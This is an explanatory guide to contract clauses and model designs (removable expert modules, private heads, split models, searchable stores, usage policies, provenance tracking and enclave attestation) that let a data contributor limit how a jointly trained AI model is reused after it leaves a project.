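> *Retention.* A shall delete the Contributed Data within 30 days after training ends, and shall delete each Update once the orchestrator has combined it with the others. A may keep one sealed copy of the Contributed Data for two years, and may open it only to investigate a fault or comply with the law.

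C should settle its exit terms before agreeing to delete the updates. Some methods of removing a member's influence from a model rely on stored updates, so deleting them early can make that influence harder to remove when the member leaves.

Microsoft's agreement lasts one year by default and does not renew automatically, partly because the data provider is likely to want a definite end to the developer's right to keep the data. The parties can set a different retention period in an attachment. The Japan Patent Office's contract is much more favourable to the AI provider, which doesn't have to delete the customer's data when the contract ends because article 5 lets it continue using the data.

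### Records and audit

C can't see what A does on A's servers. An auditor can check a provenance record, which shows where each piece of data came from, what happened to it and which models were trained on it.

> *Records.* A shall record the date, starting weights, data and purpose of every training run on a Covered Model, and everyone who receives the result. Once a year, and whenever C has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, an independent auditor may inspect these records and test any Covered Model. The auditor shall tell C only whether A has complied and, if not, how it has breached the terms.

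The last sentence protects A's trade secrets and the other members' data. Published templates offer less help with audits. Microsoft's commentary mentions an audit clause only as something the parties could add, and the Japan Patent Office provides for audits of fees but not of training. The Office's rule on audit costs is still worth adopting. The party requesting an audit pays for it, but can recover the cost if the other side has under-reported the fees by 10% or more. C could likewise pay for routine audits and recover the cost if the auditor finds an unrecorded training run.

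C can rarely quantify the loss from missing records, so ordinary damages are a weak deterrent. The European Commission's *Draft Commission Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access* (2025) includes an optional clause for such situations that lets the parties agree on penalties in advance. The party in breach can have a penalty reduced if it proves that the amount is grossly excessive compared with the damage.

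Even with good records, an audit can miss a copy. An employee who distils the model on a private machine leaves no entry in A's log, so the auditor would need other evidence to find the copy.

### Change of control and insolvency

C may trust A but not an insurer that later buys A. A ban on assigning the contract, such as the one in Microsoft's template, often doesn't cover such a purchase. If the insurer buys A's shares, A remains the party to the contract, so it hasn't assigned the contract to anyone.

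Mergers can have a similar effect on the training data. Under the Japan Patent Office's contract, the provider may not disclose its training dataset to third parties. But the commentary concludes that a company that absorbs the provider may use the dataset, because the provider no longer exists separately and has disclosed nothing to a third party. The commentary advises the parties to discuss this case and amend the contract if necessary.

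C might ask for a right to terminate whenever control of A changes. The Japan Patent Office advises start-ups to resist such clauses, since investors and stock exchanges treat them as a risk. A more acceptable version would apply only to buyers whose business conflicts with the project:

> *Change of control.* A shall notify C at least 60 days before control of A changes, or as soon as the law allows. The buyer shall confirm in writing that it will observe this agreement. If the buyer is an insurer, C may leave at once, and A shall freeze every Covered Model that contains C's contribution.

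In an insolvency, an administrator may want to sell the weights to the highest bidder. The Japan Patent Office gives the customer the right to demand the copyright in the further-trained model, free of charge, if the provider suspends payments or enters insolvency proceedings. But if STORIA Law is right that copyright does not cover weights, C could obtain the rights in the program without the weights that make it useful. A clause should therefore also require A to hand over the weights file.

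In a five-member project, giving the file to a trustee acting for all the members would be fairer than giving it to C alone. Many countries restrict clauses that take effect because a company has become insolvent, so an administrator may be able to resist the handover. A safer arrangement is to deposit a copy with the trustee at the start and give the members a licence that takes effect before any crisis.

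### Exit and the duties that survive it

Goodwin advises that the contract should settle what the owner may do with the trained model, as well as what happens to the original data. C can ask for one of five outcomes when it leaves:

- A keeps using and training the model freely.
- A keeps training it, but only for the agreed purpose.
- A freezes the current version.
- A removes C's influence by an agreed method.
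- A deletes the model.

Deletion would be out of proportion if C simply changed its mind, because B, D and E may use the detector every day and did nothing wrong. It is easier to justify after a serious breach by A. For an ordinary exit, a freeze followed by removal or retirement gives the others time to adapt:

> *Exit.* C may leave on 90 days' notice. From the exit date, A shall stop using the Contributed Data and Updates, except for the sealed copy, and shall not train, distil or transfer any Covered Model that contains C's contribution. A may still correct urgent faults. All members, including C, may use the existing version for the agreed purpose for 24 months. A shall then retire it or remove C's influence by the method in Schedule 3.

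The 90 days match Microsoft's template, which lets either side leave without giving a reason. C also needs to consider its own access to the model. Under the Japan Patent Office's contract, the customer must stop using the service immediately if the provider terminates for breach, and after three months if the contract expires. The provider keeps the model and the right to use the customer's data.

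The survival clause, which lists the terms that continue after the contract ends, needs as much attention as the exit clause. In Microsoft's template, it lists the provisions that free the trained model from restrictions, but not the one that limits the data to training the named model. That omission could cause a dispute if the parties have let the developer keep the data for a while after the contract ends. In the Japan Patent Office's contract, the provider's right to use the customer's data survives, but the list leaves out article 6, which forbids the provider to pass that data to third parties. The confidentiality clause survives, but its definition of confidential information excludes this data. A court might still infer a duty not to share it, but C should not have to rely on that.

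> *Survival.* The terms covering purpose, new training, transfer, retention, records, change of control and exit continue as long as A holds any Contributed Data, Updates or Covered Model.

A may ask for a fixed end date, because a duty without one complicates every later sale or merger. Ten years might be enough for fraud data, which ages quickly. It would be too short for genomic data, which can reveal information about patients and their relatives for decades.

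### How the published templates treat the trained model

The European Commission's model terms include one contract for data that a company must share under the Data Act and another for voluntary sharing. The voluntary contract fits an AI project more closely, and one of its examples is a farmer who shares soil data to train new AI systems. The contract for compulsory sharing has a useful survival clause, which keeps limits on how the recipient may use and share the data in force after the contract ends. The clause refers to data but not to models, so C would have to add Covered Models to it.

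| Template | The contributed data after the contract ends | The trained model after the contract ends |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | The developer deletes it, subject to any agreed retention period | No restrictions on use. The developer must keep it publicly available for a year, and after that for as long as it uses the model |
| Tiedrich and colleagues | No sample clause | No sample clause |
| European Commission, compulsory sharing | Limits on use and sharing continue | The survival clause does not mention it |
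| Japan Patent Office | The provider may keep using it and has no duty to delete it | The provider keeps it and may offer it to others, while the customer loses access |

Microsoft's template leaves the data provider with the fewest claims to the model. The provider irrevocably licenses any rights in the trained model that a legal system might recognise, now or later. It also gives up any claim to what others build with the model, and an optional clause lets the model's users enforce this waiver against the provider. These terms give users certainty, but a contributor that wants a say after exit would have to replace the whole section.

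None of these templates lets contributors limit the trained model after they leave. The European terms are the best base for C, because their limits on data already apply after the contract ends and a contributor only needs to extend them to the model. Although they are not binding, they may also help in a dispute with a powerful owner, because the Commission presents them as a benchmark for applying the Data Act's rule on unfair terms. The recommendation is now available in translation and the Commission is monitoring its uptake, according to the European Commission's *Innovative technologies and data in contracts*. A Commission expert group has been working on model terms for "AI contracting" since July 2026, but that phrase refers to using AI to make contracts, so the group's work may not cover limits on trained models.

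### Common drafting failures

**"To improve our services"** could describe almost any training A does, including work on services it hasn't launched yet. A longer list of purposes can be just as broad. Article 5 of the Japan Patent Office's contract lists five, including serving other customers, developing additional features and further training. C should replace such wording with the task and field of use, and allow improvements only as Maintenance Training.

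A can comply with the clause "A shall delete all files containing C's data" and still keep every model weight. The clause has to name updates, weights, derived models, distilled models and synthetic data, and specify what happens to each. The certificate of deletion should cover the same items.

If a contract says only that "A shall ensure that no one uses the model for other purposes", C would have no way of discovering a breach. A weaker promise backed by evidence is more useful, such as a duty to log every training run and let an auditor compare the log with the computing bills. Tiedrich and colleagues add that going to court is slow and expensive, and that money may be a poor remedy once someone has used the data.

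The Japan Patent Office's contract terms limit the provider's liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except for intentional or grossly negligent conduct. If a contributor gets the model free in return for its data, the provider's liability to it could therefore be capped at zero. Microsoft's optional cap does not apply to unauthorised use of the training data. The contributor should ask for the same exception and extend it to unauthorised training of any Covered Model.

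## Designing the model so that one member's part can be withheld or removed

A contract can require A to stop using C's contribution, but A would struggle to comply once federated averaging has mixed that contribution into every weight. Some designs avoid this by keeping C's contribution in a separate part of the system. C can withdraw that part without A's help if C holds it, but must rely on A to remove it if A does.

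### How FlexOlmo keeps contributions apart

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model built from modules that different data owners train separately. The owners keep their data and don't have to train at the same time.

FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts. In an ordinary language model, each layer has an attention part, which relates tokens (words or pieces of words) to one another, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A mixture of experts has several feed-forward networks in each layer, and a small component called the router selects a few of them for each token. Developers usually choose this design to save computing power, but FlexOlmo uses it to give each data owner its own set of networks, called an expert module.

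C would contribute like this:

1. C downloads a public model, trained on data that anyone may use.
2. C copies the model's feed-forward networks, so that each layer has the public original and C's copy.
3. C trains its copy on its own data. The public original and the attention parts are frozen, meaning that their weights stay the same.
4. C also trains a short list of numbers that tells the router which text suits its module.
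5. C sends the module and the list to A, which adds them to the shared model.

B, D and E each do this with the same public model. Because every module is trained to work with that model, the modules also work reasonably well with one another. When Shi and colleagues left out this joint training, the average score fell to 38.8, not far above the 36.9 that the public model scored alone.

### The router and the removal of a module

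Developers normally train a router on everyone's data together, which would defeat the purpose here. FlexOlmo's router is a table with one row per module, and each owner produces its own row. C runs a sample of its documents through a ready-made program that turns each document into a list of numbers reflecting its content. The average of these lists is C's starting row, which C then adjusts while training its module. A stacks the rows to form the router, which scores each module for each token:

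score of module i = rᵢ · x + bᵢ

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the token at that layer, rᵢ is the module's row, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The correction bᵢ is negative for every private module and zero for the public one. It is necessary because C's row was trained against only the public row, not B's or D's.

Suppose x is (2, 1) and the correction is −0.5. The public row (1, 1) scores 3, C's row (2, 0) scores 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, and D's row (0, 2) scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. A router that uses two modules per token would choose C's and the public one. If A deletes C's module and row, the router chooses the public module and D's. Their scores are still 3 and 1.5, and nobody has to retrain anything.

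Removing C's module leaves the model that would have existed if C had never joined, because C never changed the shared layers and no other member used C's module in training.

An optional step to improve the router weakens this guarantee. Each owner selects public documents that resemble its private ones, and A then tunes all the rows together on those documents. After this tuning, the other members' rows are influenced by C's module and by the public documents chosen to resemble C's data. A can go back to the untuned rows if it has kept them. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the untuned router scored about one point lower on average.

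### FlexOlmo's results

The public model had 7 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens of web text. Seven datasets stood in for private collections: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. The researchers held all seven, so the separate owners were simulated. They trained each module on 50 billion tokens. The combined model had 37 billion weights but used 20 billion for any one token, because the router sent each token to four of the eight modules.

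A smaller test with the public data and three of the private datasets compared FlexOlmo with other methods on 24 tasks.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Averaging the weights of separately trained models (best version) | 42.2 |
| Combining the outputs of separately trained models | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo, untuned router | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo, tuned router | 47.8 |
| Mixture of experts trained on pooled data, same computing power | 46.3 |
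| Mixture of experts trained on all the pooled data, twice the computing power | 51.5 |

Keeping the data apart therefore lowered the score by 3.7 points compared with pooling all of it, although the pooled model also needed twice the computing power. With all eight modules and 31 tasks, FlexOlmo scored 52.4, against 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for the best alternative merging method. Shi and colleagues report an average gain of 41% over the public model, but the averages in their tables rise by about 30% in the smaller test and 24% in the larger one. Most of the improvement came from specialised skills. The mathematics score rose from 8.2 to 48.5, while the score on nine general multiple-choice tests rose only from 68.7 to 70.8.

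To test withdrawal, the researchers removed the news module. The model got worse at writing news and changed little on unrelated tasks. This was a mild test, because the full model scored 80.7 for news writing and the public model already scored 76.0. Removing the mathematics module would probably do far more damage, which would give the other members more reason to ask for a long notice period.

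Shi and colleagues also tried to extract training data. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematics documents and generated ten continuations per document. They counted a document as extracted if at least one continuation was nearly identical to the original. They extracted 0.7% of the documents from FlexOlmo and 1.6% from a model trained only on the mathematics data. The public model, which was not trained on these documents, reproduced 0.1% of them, apparently because some texts continue predictably.

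The researchers regard these rates as a likely upper bound for this attack, because the mathematics data was the smallest set and the module was trained on it three times. A better attack might recover more. The researchers recommend that owners of sensitive data train their modules with differential privacy. C should also plan for the higher of the two rates, since A can run C's module without the others.

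### Who can remove the module

Whoever runs a FlexOlmo model controls the members' parts in it. C has sent A a file of weights, and A can delete it from the working system while keeping a copy elsewhere. Ai2 (2025), the American research institute behind FlexOlmo, nevertheless says the design keeps data owners in control even after deployment. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, said an owner could opt out "without any major damage", and the experiments support his claim about damage.

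Anyone with a copy of a module can also rework it. In *FlexMoRE*, Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) subtracted the public model's weights from each of six published FlexOlmo modules and compressed the differences into much smaller add-ons, without any training data or further training. The resulting model had 10.75 billion weights instead of 33.27 billion and scored slightly higher on average, 47.18 against 45.46. The smaller size helps members with limited computing power. But A could compress C's module the same way, and the resulting file would look nothing like the one C sent.

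C could keep the module on its own machines and process tokens on request. But FlexOlmo has 32 layers, and the router may send tokens to C's module in any of them, so generating a single token could require 32 exchanges between A and C. An enclave, a protected part of a processor, is a more practical way to let A run the module without being able to copy it.

### Later work on removable modules

FlexOlmo's clean removal depends on keeping the shared layers frozen, but some abilities can't be trained under that constraint. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) added modules for mathematics, code, tool use and safety to a finished chat model. The tool-use module scored 20.3 on tool use with the shared layers frozen, about the same as before training, and 46.4 when the layers that read and produce tokens were unfrozen. Reinforcement learning, in which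 a model improves by trial and error, also required changes to the attention layers.

Morrison and colleagues averaged the changed layers across the modules. The combined model scored 49.1, close to the 50.5 of a model retrained on everything. But if C had contributed one of those modules, deleting it would leave C's influence in the averaged layers. To remove it, A would have to average those layers again without C's version and retrain the router, which is feasible only if A has kept every member's version separately. C should therefore ask which layers its training will change, because a model described as "modular" may still have layers that combine members' contributions.

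Singha, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *DistMoE*, adapted the approach to models that answer questions about images, with five public datasets playing the part of five members. They removed one module at a time:

| Module removed | Score on GQA questions | Score on TextVQA questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.35 | 42.66 |
| GQA | 43.37 | 34.82 |
| TextVQA | 55.69 | 45.19 |
| All five (public model) | 13.75 | 17.72 |

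Without the GQA module, the model still did far better on GQA questions than the public model, which suggests that it learned similar skills from the other datasets. Removing the TextVQA module even improved the answers to TextVQA questions. So a contributor can't assume that withdrawing its module will make the model worse, and a drop in scores is a poor test of whether A has removed a module. Singha and colleagues state that excluding a module disables its influence when the model is used, and that their method offers no formal privacy guarantee.

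The router row can also reveal something about a member's data. *MetaMoE* (2026) points out that FlexOlmo's row starts as the average of numerical representations of a member's private documents, and proposes mixing in public documents to obscure it. The criticism is somewhat overstated, because C adjusts the row during training and sends only the adjusted version. Still, the row has to indicate what kind of text C's module suits, and a drug company might not want rivals to know even that.

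### Shared layers and private outputs in MELLODDY

In the MELLODDY project, ten drug companies trained models together for three years without showing one another their data or even their research questions. Each company wanted to predict how molecules would behave in its own lab tests. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes a model divided into two parts. All ten companies shared the trunk, which turns a molecule's structure into a list of useful features. Each company kept a private head, which turns those features into predictions for particular tests.

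In every training step, each company computed updates for the shared trunk and its own head. It applied the head's update locally and sent only the trunk's update to the server, hidden by secure aggregation. The companies also added a mask that they all knew but the server operator didn't, so the operator couldn't read even the combined update. At the end of training, each company had the shared trunk and its own head.

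The data covered more than 2.6 billion measurements, 21 million molecules and 40,000 laboratory tests, according to *MELLODDY* (2022), the paper on the scientific results. All ten companies got better models than they could train alone, but the gains were small:

- **Sorting molecules into active and inactive:** typically 4% better.
- **Estimating the strength of an effect:** typically 2% better.
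- **Range of molecules with confident predictions:** typically 10% wider.

The first two figures measure how much of the gap to a perfect score was closed. The review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts the companies' starting scores for sorting at 0.6 to 0.8, so a company that started at 0.70 would have reached about 0.712. Gains were larger for tests of toxicity and of how the body processes a drug. Computing cost $1.19 million in the third year. Companies still find the general approach worth pursuing. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* reports that five are now piloting federated learning for antibodies and other biological drugs in a project called FAITE.

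A private head protects what a company is working on. Because C never shares its head, no other member can get predictions from it, distil it or sell it, and C has no head to withdraw. The trunk doesn't protect C in this way, because C's influence is mixed with that of the other members, as in any federated model, and every member can attach a new head to the trunk for a new purpose. To remove C's influence, the members would have to retrain the trunk, or at least the affected parts if they had planned for that from the start.

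A company's departure can reveal what was in its data. Oldenhof and colleagues report that an attacker who saw a single company's update could tell with over 90% accuracy whether a given molecule was in its data. Secure aggregation prevents this by hiding which company an update came from. But if a molecule seems to be present while all ten companies are training and absent after C leaves, it probably belonged to C. The researchers suggest letting companies join or leave only in groups. This conflicts with an individual right to leave at any time, so an exit clause might let C stop at the next planned break between training runs.

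### Splitting the model so that it needs the contributor

C has the strongest position if the model can't produce an answer without C's part. In split learning, C keeps the first layers of a network and A keeps the rest. C runs a record through its layers and sends the results to A, which completes the calculation. During training, A sends back the gradients C needs to adjust its layers. In principle, the network can be as accurate as one trained in a single place, because the calculation is the same.

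Vertical federated learning applies a similar idea to members that hold different information about the same people. Suppose bank A knows its customers' payments, and telephone company C knows how long those customers have had their phone numbers, which helps to detect fraud. Each computes a partial score for a transaction. A adds the two scores and converts the sum s into a probability of fraud with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). If A's score is −1.0 and C's is 2.2, the sum is 1.2 and the probability is 77%. With A's score alone, the probability would be 27%, and A would probably let the payment through.

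If C stops answering, A loses that information at once, whatever the contract allows. C can also limit the number of queries, or refuse queries made for a new purpose if it can recognize them. A request about a customer looks much the same whether A is checking for fraud or scoring a loan application, so C may have to require a separate connection for each use.

This veto works only if C's part is hard to replace. Suppose five hospitals each run their own first layers and A holds the common upper layers. If C leaves, the other four can carry on, and the upper layers retain what they learned from C. The telephone company, by contrast, has a veto because no other member has its information about those customers.

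Even then, A can prepare for C's departure. It can store C's partial scores and reuse them for known customers until they go out of date, or train a substitute to predict them from its own data. The numbers C sends may also disclose something about the records behind them. A has good reason to be wary of this design because every query depends on C's servers, and a fault or a dispute over fees could shut down fraud detection for everyone. A could fairly ask C to accept a notice period and a duty to keep the service running.

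### Keeping the data in a searchable store

The model can also look things up in C's data instead of training on it. *SILO Language Models* (2023) presents a language model trained only on public-domain and permissively licensed text, with a separate store for material that carries more legal risk. When the model predicts the next word, it searches the store for similar passages and checks which words followed them. It then combines the two predictions:

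final probability = λ × probability from the store + (1 − λ) × probability from the model

The number λ sets how much weight the store gets relative to the model. Suppose a doctor asks about a treatment that only C's guidelines mention. The model alone gives the correct drug name a probability of 0.05, the store gives it 0.80, and λ is 0.3. The final probability is 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.275. If C removes its guidelines and the model runs without the store, the probability returns to 0.05. Many newer systems use a simpler method and insert the passages they find into the model's prompt.

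Without the store, the SILO model did poorly on subjects that its training text didn't cover. The store closed much of the gap to Pythia, a model trained without such restrictions, and sometimes put SILO ahead. Making the store larger also helped. These results measure how well the model predicts text, so they don't show that lookup could replace training for a tumour detector, which has to learn to recognise shapes it has never seen.

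C's data can be removed by deleting its entries, which leaves no trace in the weights. The system can also show which sentence an answer came from, which helps C check how its data is used. But the store contains readable records instead of weights, so giving A a copy exposes more than giving it a module would. C is much safer if it hosts the store itself and answers searches one at a time, though A could still save the passages it receives and train on them later.

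### What each design does about secondary training uses

None of the designs prevents all five secondary training uses. The table assumes that C keeps its raw records and, in the last column, hosts the store.

| Secondary training use | Removable module | Private head, shared trunk | Split model | Searchable store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on kept data | Not possible without C's records | Not possible without C's records | Limited to outputs A has saved | Limited to passages A has saved |
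| Further training for a new purpose | Possible with any copy of the module | Possible with the trunk | Needs C, unless A has a substitute | Possible, but the weights contain nothing from C |
| Distillation | Possible until removal | Possible for the trunk, not for C's head | Possible while C answers | Possible while C answers |
| Generating synthetic data | Possible until removal | The trunk can help to label artificial molecules | Possible while C answers, if the model is generative | Possible, and may repeat C's passages |
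| Handing the weights to others | Possible, including the module | Possible for the trunk | Recipient still needs C | Recipient gets no access to the store |

All of these designs are vulnerable to distillation. Suppose A records a million answers from the complete model in March and trains a smaller model on them. C withdraws its module in June, and A deletes every copy. The smaller model still has some of what C's module contributed, and it has no module to remove. The same is true of a model trained on answers that relied on C's store or C's half of a split network. C can limit queries to its own store or half, but if its module is on A's servers, C depends on the contractual ban on distillation.

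### Accuracy, removal and remaining exposure

| Design | Accuracy cost | Cost of removing C | What C remains exposed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removable module | 3.7 points below training on all the pooled data in FlexOlmo's smaller test | Deleting a module and a router row; the model may lose C's speciality | Hidden copies, distilled models and some extractable text |
| Private head, shared trunk | Small gains over working alone in MELLODDY | Nothing for the head; retraining for the trunk | Any use of the trunk by any member |
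| Split model | Can match ordinary training, but every query is slower | C stops answering; the others may lose the service | Saved outputs and substitutes for C's part |
| Searchable store | Small for some text tasks; unsuitable for many others | Deleting entries or closing access | Saved passages and models trained on them |

The accuracy figures come from different tasks, so they can't be ranked against one another. The choice of design depends more on the kind of data a member holds. A ministry with confidential reports could host a store, since reports are valuable largely for facts that a model can look up. A company that has customers in common with other members, but holds unique information about them, could insist on a split model. A hospital whose scans resemble everyone else's has less leverage, and a removable module may be the most it can get. The module experiments described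 here used language models and models that answer questions about images, so the hospital should first ask for a trial on scans.

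## Attaching permitted uses to data and enforcing them by machine

If A runs the shared model on its own servers, C has to trust A to respect the agreed limits. Software can enforce some of those limits instead. C writes them in a form that a computer can check, keeps them attached to the data, and lets only programs that comply with them read the data. Without the last step, A can still ignore the limits.

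### Usage policies in ODRL

A usage policy is a machine-readable statement of what recipients may do with a dataset. European data spaces, which are networks for exchanging data under common rules, write these policies in the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL). The World Wide Web Consortium published the current standard, *ODRL Vocabulary & Expression 2.2*, in 2018. According to *Extracting ODRL Policies from Business Process Models* (2026), the International Data Spaces Association requires ODRL for usage policies in its Dataspace Protocol, and the European data and cloud initiative Gaia-X has adopted ODRL's model.

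An ODRL policy consists of permissions, prohibitions and duties. Each rule names an action and the asset it applies to, and may add conditions such as a purpose. C's policy might look like this, with short names in place of the web identifiers a real policy would use:

```
{
  "type": "Agreement",
  "assigner": "hospital-C",
  "assignee": "owner-A",
  "permission": [{
    "target": "ct-scans",
    "action": "ai-train",
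    "constraint": [{
      "leftOperand": "purpose",
      "operator": "eq",
      "rightOperand": "tumour-detection"
    }]
  }],
  "prohibition": [{
    "target": "finished-weights",
    "action": "ai-train"
  }]
}
```

The permission lets A train on the scans to detect tumours. The prohibition stops A from training the finished weights any further.

*Extending the W3C Data Privacy Vocabulary* (2026) gives a sample policy for a similar case, in which Leipzig's university clinic lets an institute in Koblenz use an X-ray image. The policy limits the purpose to medical, rehabilitation and nursing research and names consent as the legal basis. It leaves out some duties under Germany's Health Data Use Act, such as registering the research project and publishing the results. ODRL can represent duties, but the terms for these were not ready.

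"No further training" has a similar problem. W3C's *ODRL Version 2.1 Ontology*, an older version, has the actions "derive" and "secondaryUse" but none for training. The "ai-train" action in C's policy comes from W3C's *ODRL AI Vocabulary Profile*, an add-on whose first line calls it a very early and incomplete draft. C can write the ban, but only in draft vocabulary that A's software may not recognise. The draft also lists competing vocabularies from other groups and says they overlap and cannot work together. Another add-on, AIUP, covers the intended and excluded uses of AI systems under the EU's AI Act, so it is closer to a field-of-use clause than to a training ban.

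Two systems can also interpret the same policy differently. *Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL* (2025) points out that each data space system evaluates policies by its own method. If A asks to train a model that measures tumours, one system might treat this as tumour detection and allow it, while another might refuse. The paper proposes formal rules for comparing A's request with C's policy before any data is transferred.

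### Consent codes for health data

Genomics repositories use a simpler system, the Data Use Ontology (DUO) from the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH). It turns common conditions in patient consent forms into standard codes. More than 200,000 datasets carry these codes.

| Code | What it means |
|---|---|
| GRU | Any research |
| HMB | Health, medical or biomedical research only |
| DS | Research on a named disease only |
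| NCU | No commercial use |
| NMDS | No research on methods, such as software development, beyond what the other codes allow |

Software can match a researcher's purpose with these codes by using a hierarchy of diseases. For a melanoma study, it returns datasets open to melanoma research or to cancer research in general. It leaves out datasets restricted to melanoma when the study is of cancer in general, because the researcher might use them to study other cancers.

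DUO has no code for AI training. The closest is NMDS, which allows more than its name suggests. If C labels its scans "DS: lung cancer" and "NMDS", the matching rules still make them available to someone developing lung cancer software, but not to someone developing general image-analysis software. Neither label limits what happens to the finished model.

Pandit and Esteves note in *Enhancing Data Use Ontology (DUO) for Health-Data Sharing* that DUO's codes contain only text descriptions, without explicit permissions, prohibitions or obligations. They explore expressing the codes in ODRL. With the codes in ODRL, a hospital could combine a familiar consent code with a ban on further training, once ODRL has a settled term for training. GA4GH warns that nobody has validated DUO as a tool for complying with the GDPR, so a DUO match doesn't show that a use is lawful.

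### Tracing records back to their contributor

Labels are easy to lose. Anyone can delete one, and ordinary processing does so by accident when it merges files, splits text into tokens and packs the tokens together for training. If C later withdraws, A may no longer know which records came from C.

Xue (2026), in *OriginBlame*, presents a program that preserves this link. In a joint project, A could use it like this:

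1. A registers each contributor and the files it supplied.
2. Whenever A's software writes a training record, OriginBlame stores a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the record's content, together with the record's sources.
3. When the software turns documents into tokens, OriginBlame notes how many tokens each document produced. Adding up these counts shows where each document is in the packed file.
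4. If C withdraws, A marks C as revoked. A query then follows the links from C to its files and records and returns an exact list. For packed data, it returns a mask showing which parts to remove.

Xue tested the program on 219,555 pages of Chinese Wikipedia, which had 482,543 contributors. In a sample of 10,000 records, the test compared removing one contributor's records with deleting the whole dataset:

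| Records linked to the contributor | Deleting everything removes |
|---|---|
| 7,953 | 1.3 times as many |
| 1,712 | 5.8 times as many |
| 499 | 20 times as many |
| 99 | 101 times as many |

Deleting the whole dataset is an extreme comparison, because deleting file by file would have worked just as well in this test, where each record came from a single page. Xue's test on the Linux operating system's source code is a better guide to file-level tools. Removing the contributions of Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, file by file would delete nine times as many lines as necessary in a set of 1,000 files, but only 1.3 times as many in the full set of about 44,000. So if A keeps each hospital's scans in separate files, a file-level tool may be enough. Record-level tracking is more useful when contributors' data ends up in the same files.

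How much tracking slows processing depends mainly on the software. On the Wikipedia data, it slowed one common framework, Hugging Face Datasets, by 1.3% to 4% and another, Datatrove, by 2.1% to 19%. On the Linux files, which are small and quick to process, Datatrove slowed by as much as 41%. Storage for the tokenised Wikipedia data grew by 23% to 33%. Finding all of a contributor's records among 220,000 took less than a tenth of a second.

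Editing the data breaks some links, because a changed record has a different hash. After Xue edited about 10% of the records, deleted 5% and added 5%, the program recovered 96% to 98% of the links, first by matching hashes and then by comparing meaning.

OriginBlame can't reliably add tracking to a dataset retroactively, and it doesn't identify who supplied a record. If A never registers C's files, C's records won't appear in the list, so an auditor should compare the register with C's delivery receipts. Even an exact list only identifies the data, and removing the data's influence from the weights requires unlearning.

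### Provenance tools and standards in use

Tools that track whole files or datasets are more popular than research tools for machine learning provenance. Xue lists more than 15,000 stars on the software platform GitHub for DVC, which tracks versions of data files, and more than 5,000 each for LakeFS and Delta Lake. Stars are closer to bookmarks than to a count of users. Two provenance tools designed for machine learning, yProv4ML and DLProv, have low adoption.

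Standards help different tools exchange these records. The W3C's PROV standard, published in 2013, defines a common way to describe where data came from, what happened to it and who was responsible. Croissant, a format that the industry group MLCommons released in 2024, describes datasets for machine learning. The dataset platforms Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML support it. Adopting either standard doesn't guarantee that A records every contributor's data separately, so the members still need to agree on the level of detail.

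In *Reconciling exports and sovereignty in the context of AI-enabled systems*, Addad, Blanchette and colleagues propose that data tracking be combined with signed training logs and secure execution environments for use among allied states. They work with the defence company Thales, which supplies AI-enabled systems. Under their plan, a state can authorise the supplier to use part of its data for an export model, and can train a separate version on data it never shares.

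They also argue that data used only to train an exportable system may often be suitable for export too, because the model already contains what it learned from the data. A ministry could use the same reasoning as a safeguard. If it would refuse to export the data, it should be cautious about approving the export of a model trained on that data.

### Releasing data only to an approved program

An enclave can prove to outsiders which program it is running. Engineers call this proof attestation. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, describe a system that uses it to control data from phones. With C and A in place of the phones and Google, it would work like this:

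1. The members agree on a training program and write an access policy that identifies it by its fingerprint. Changing a single line of the program would change the fingerprint.
2. A key service starts in an enclave. The processor measures the service's software, meaning that it computes the fingerprint, and signs a report that C can trace back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. C checks the report and the policy. If both are acceptable, C encrypts its scans so that only the key service can unlock them, and binds the policy to them.
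4. A starts the training program in another enclave and requests the decryption key. The key service compares that program's fingerprint with the policy.
5. If they match, the key service sends the key to the enclave. If A has started a program to train an insurance model, it gets no key and can't read the scans.
6. The approved program trains the model and releases the results that the policy allows. Any intermediate data that leaves the enclave stays encrypted.

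The policy can also limit how often a program may read the data. This protects differential privacy, because A could otherwise run the same analysis many times and average out the random noise.

Deletion becomes easier too. Once the key service deletes its key, every encrypted copy of the scans becomes unreadable, including backups A forgot about. Any intermediate data whose encryption depends on that key becomes unreadable too. C therefore gets some of the control Ukraine has over its battlefield images without having to run the computers itself.

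### Enclave training for Google's keyboard

Google now uses this approach to train language models for its phone keyboard, Gboard, according to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes Google's earlier use of the same basic design in production to study how people use generative AI.

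Google's older system trained the model on phones. The phones now upload encrypted training data, and enclaves on Google's servers train the model on it. Google publishes the access policies and approved programs in a public log, so outsiders can inspect every program that might process an upload.

The new system collected 17.8 million uploads for a Japanese model in about six days and used all of them, while the older system used data from 8.5 million devices over 38 days. An English model took three weeks to train instead of two months and used a third of the privacy budget, which measures how much a model could reveal about a user's data. In a live test, people typed about as well with it as with the previous model.

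These models are small, with at most 10 million weights. Daly and colleagues say that much larger models may need graphics processors in the enclaves and faster communication between machines.

Google's keys also expire. If a key lasts 30 days and A spends the first six collecting data, the approved program has 24 days left to produce results. An expiry date could enforce the retention clause in C's contract, although Google's key service enforces expiry only on a best-effort basis.

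### What an approved program can still release

Attestation shows which program is running, but C still has to check what that program does. Google's programs can give the operator readable results, including versions of the model saved during training. If A receives readable weights, the policy attached to the scans won't limit what A does with them.

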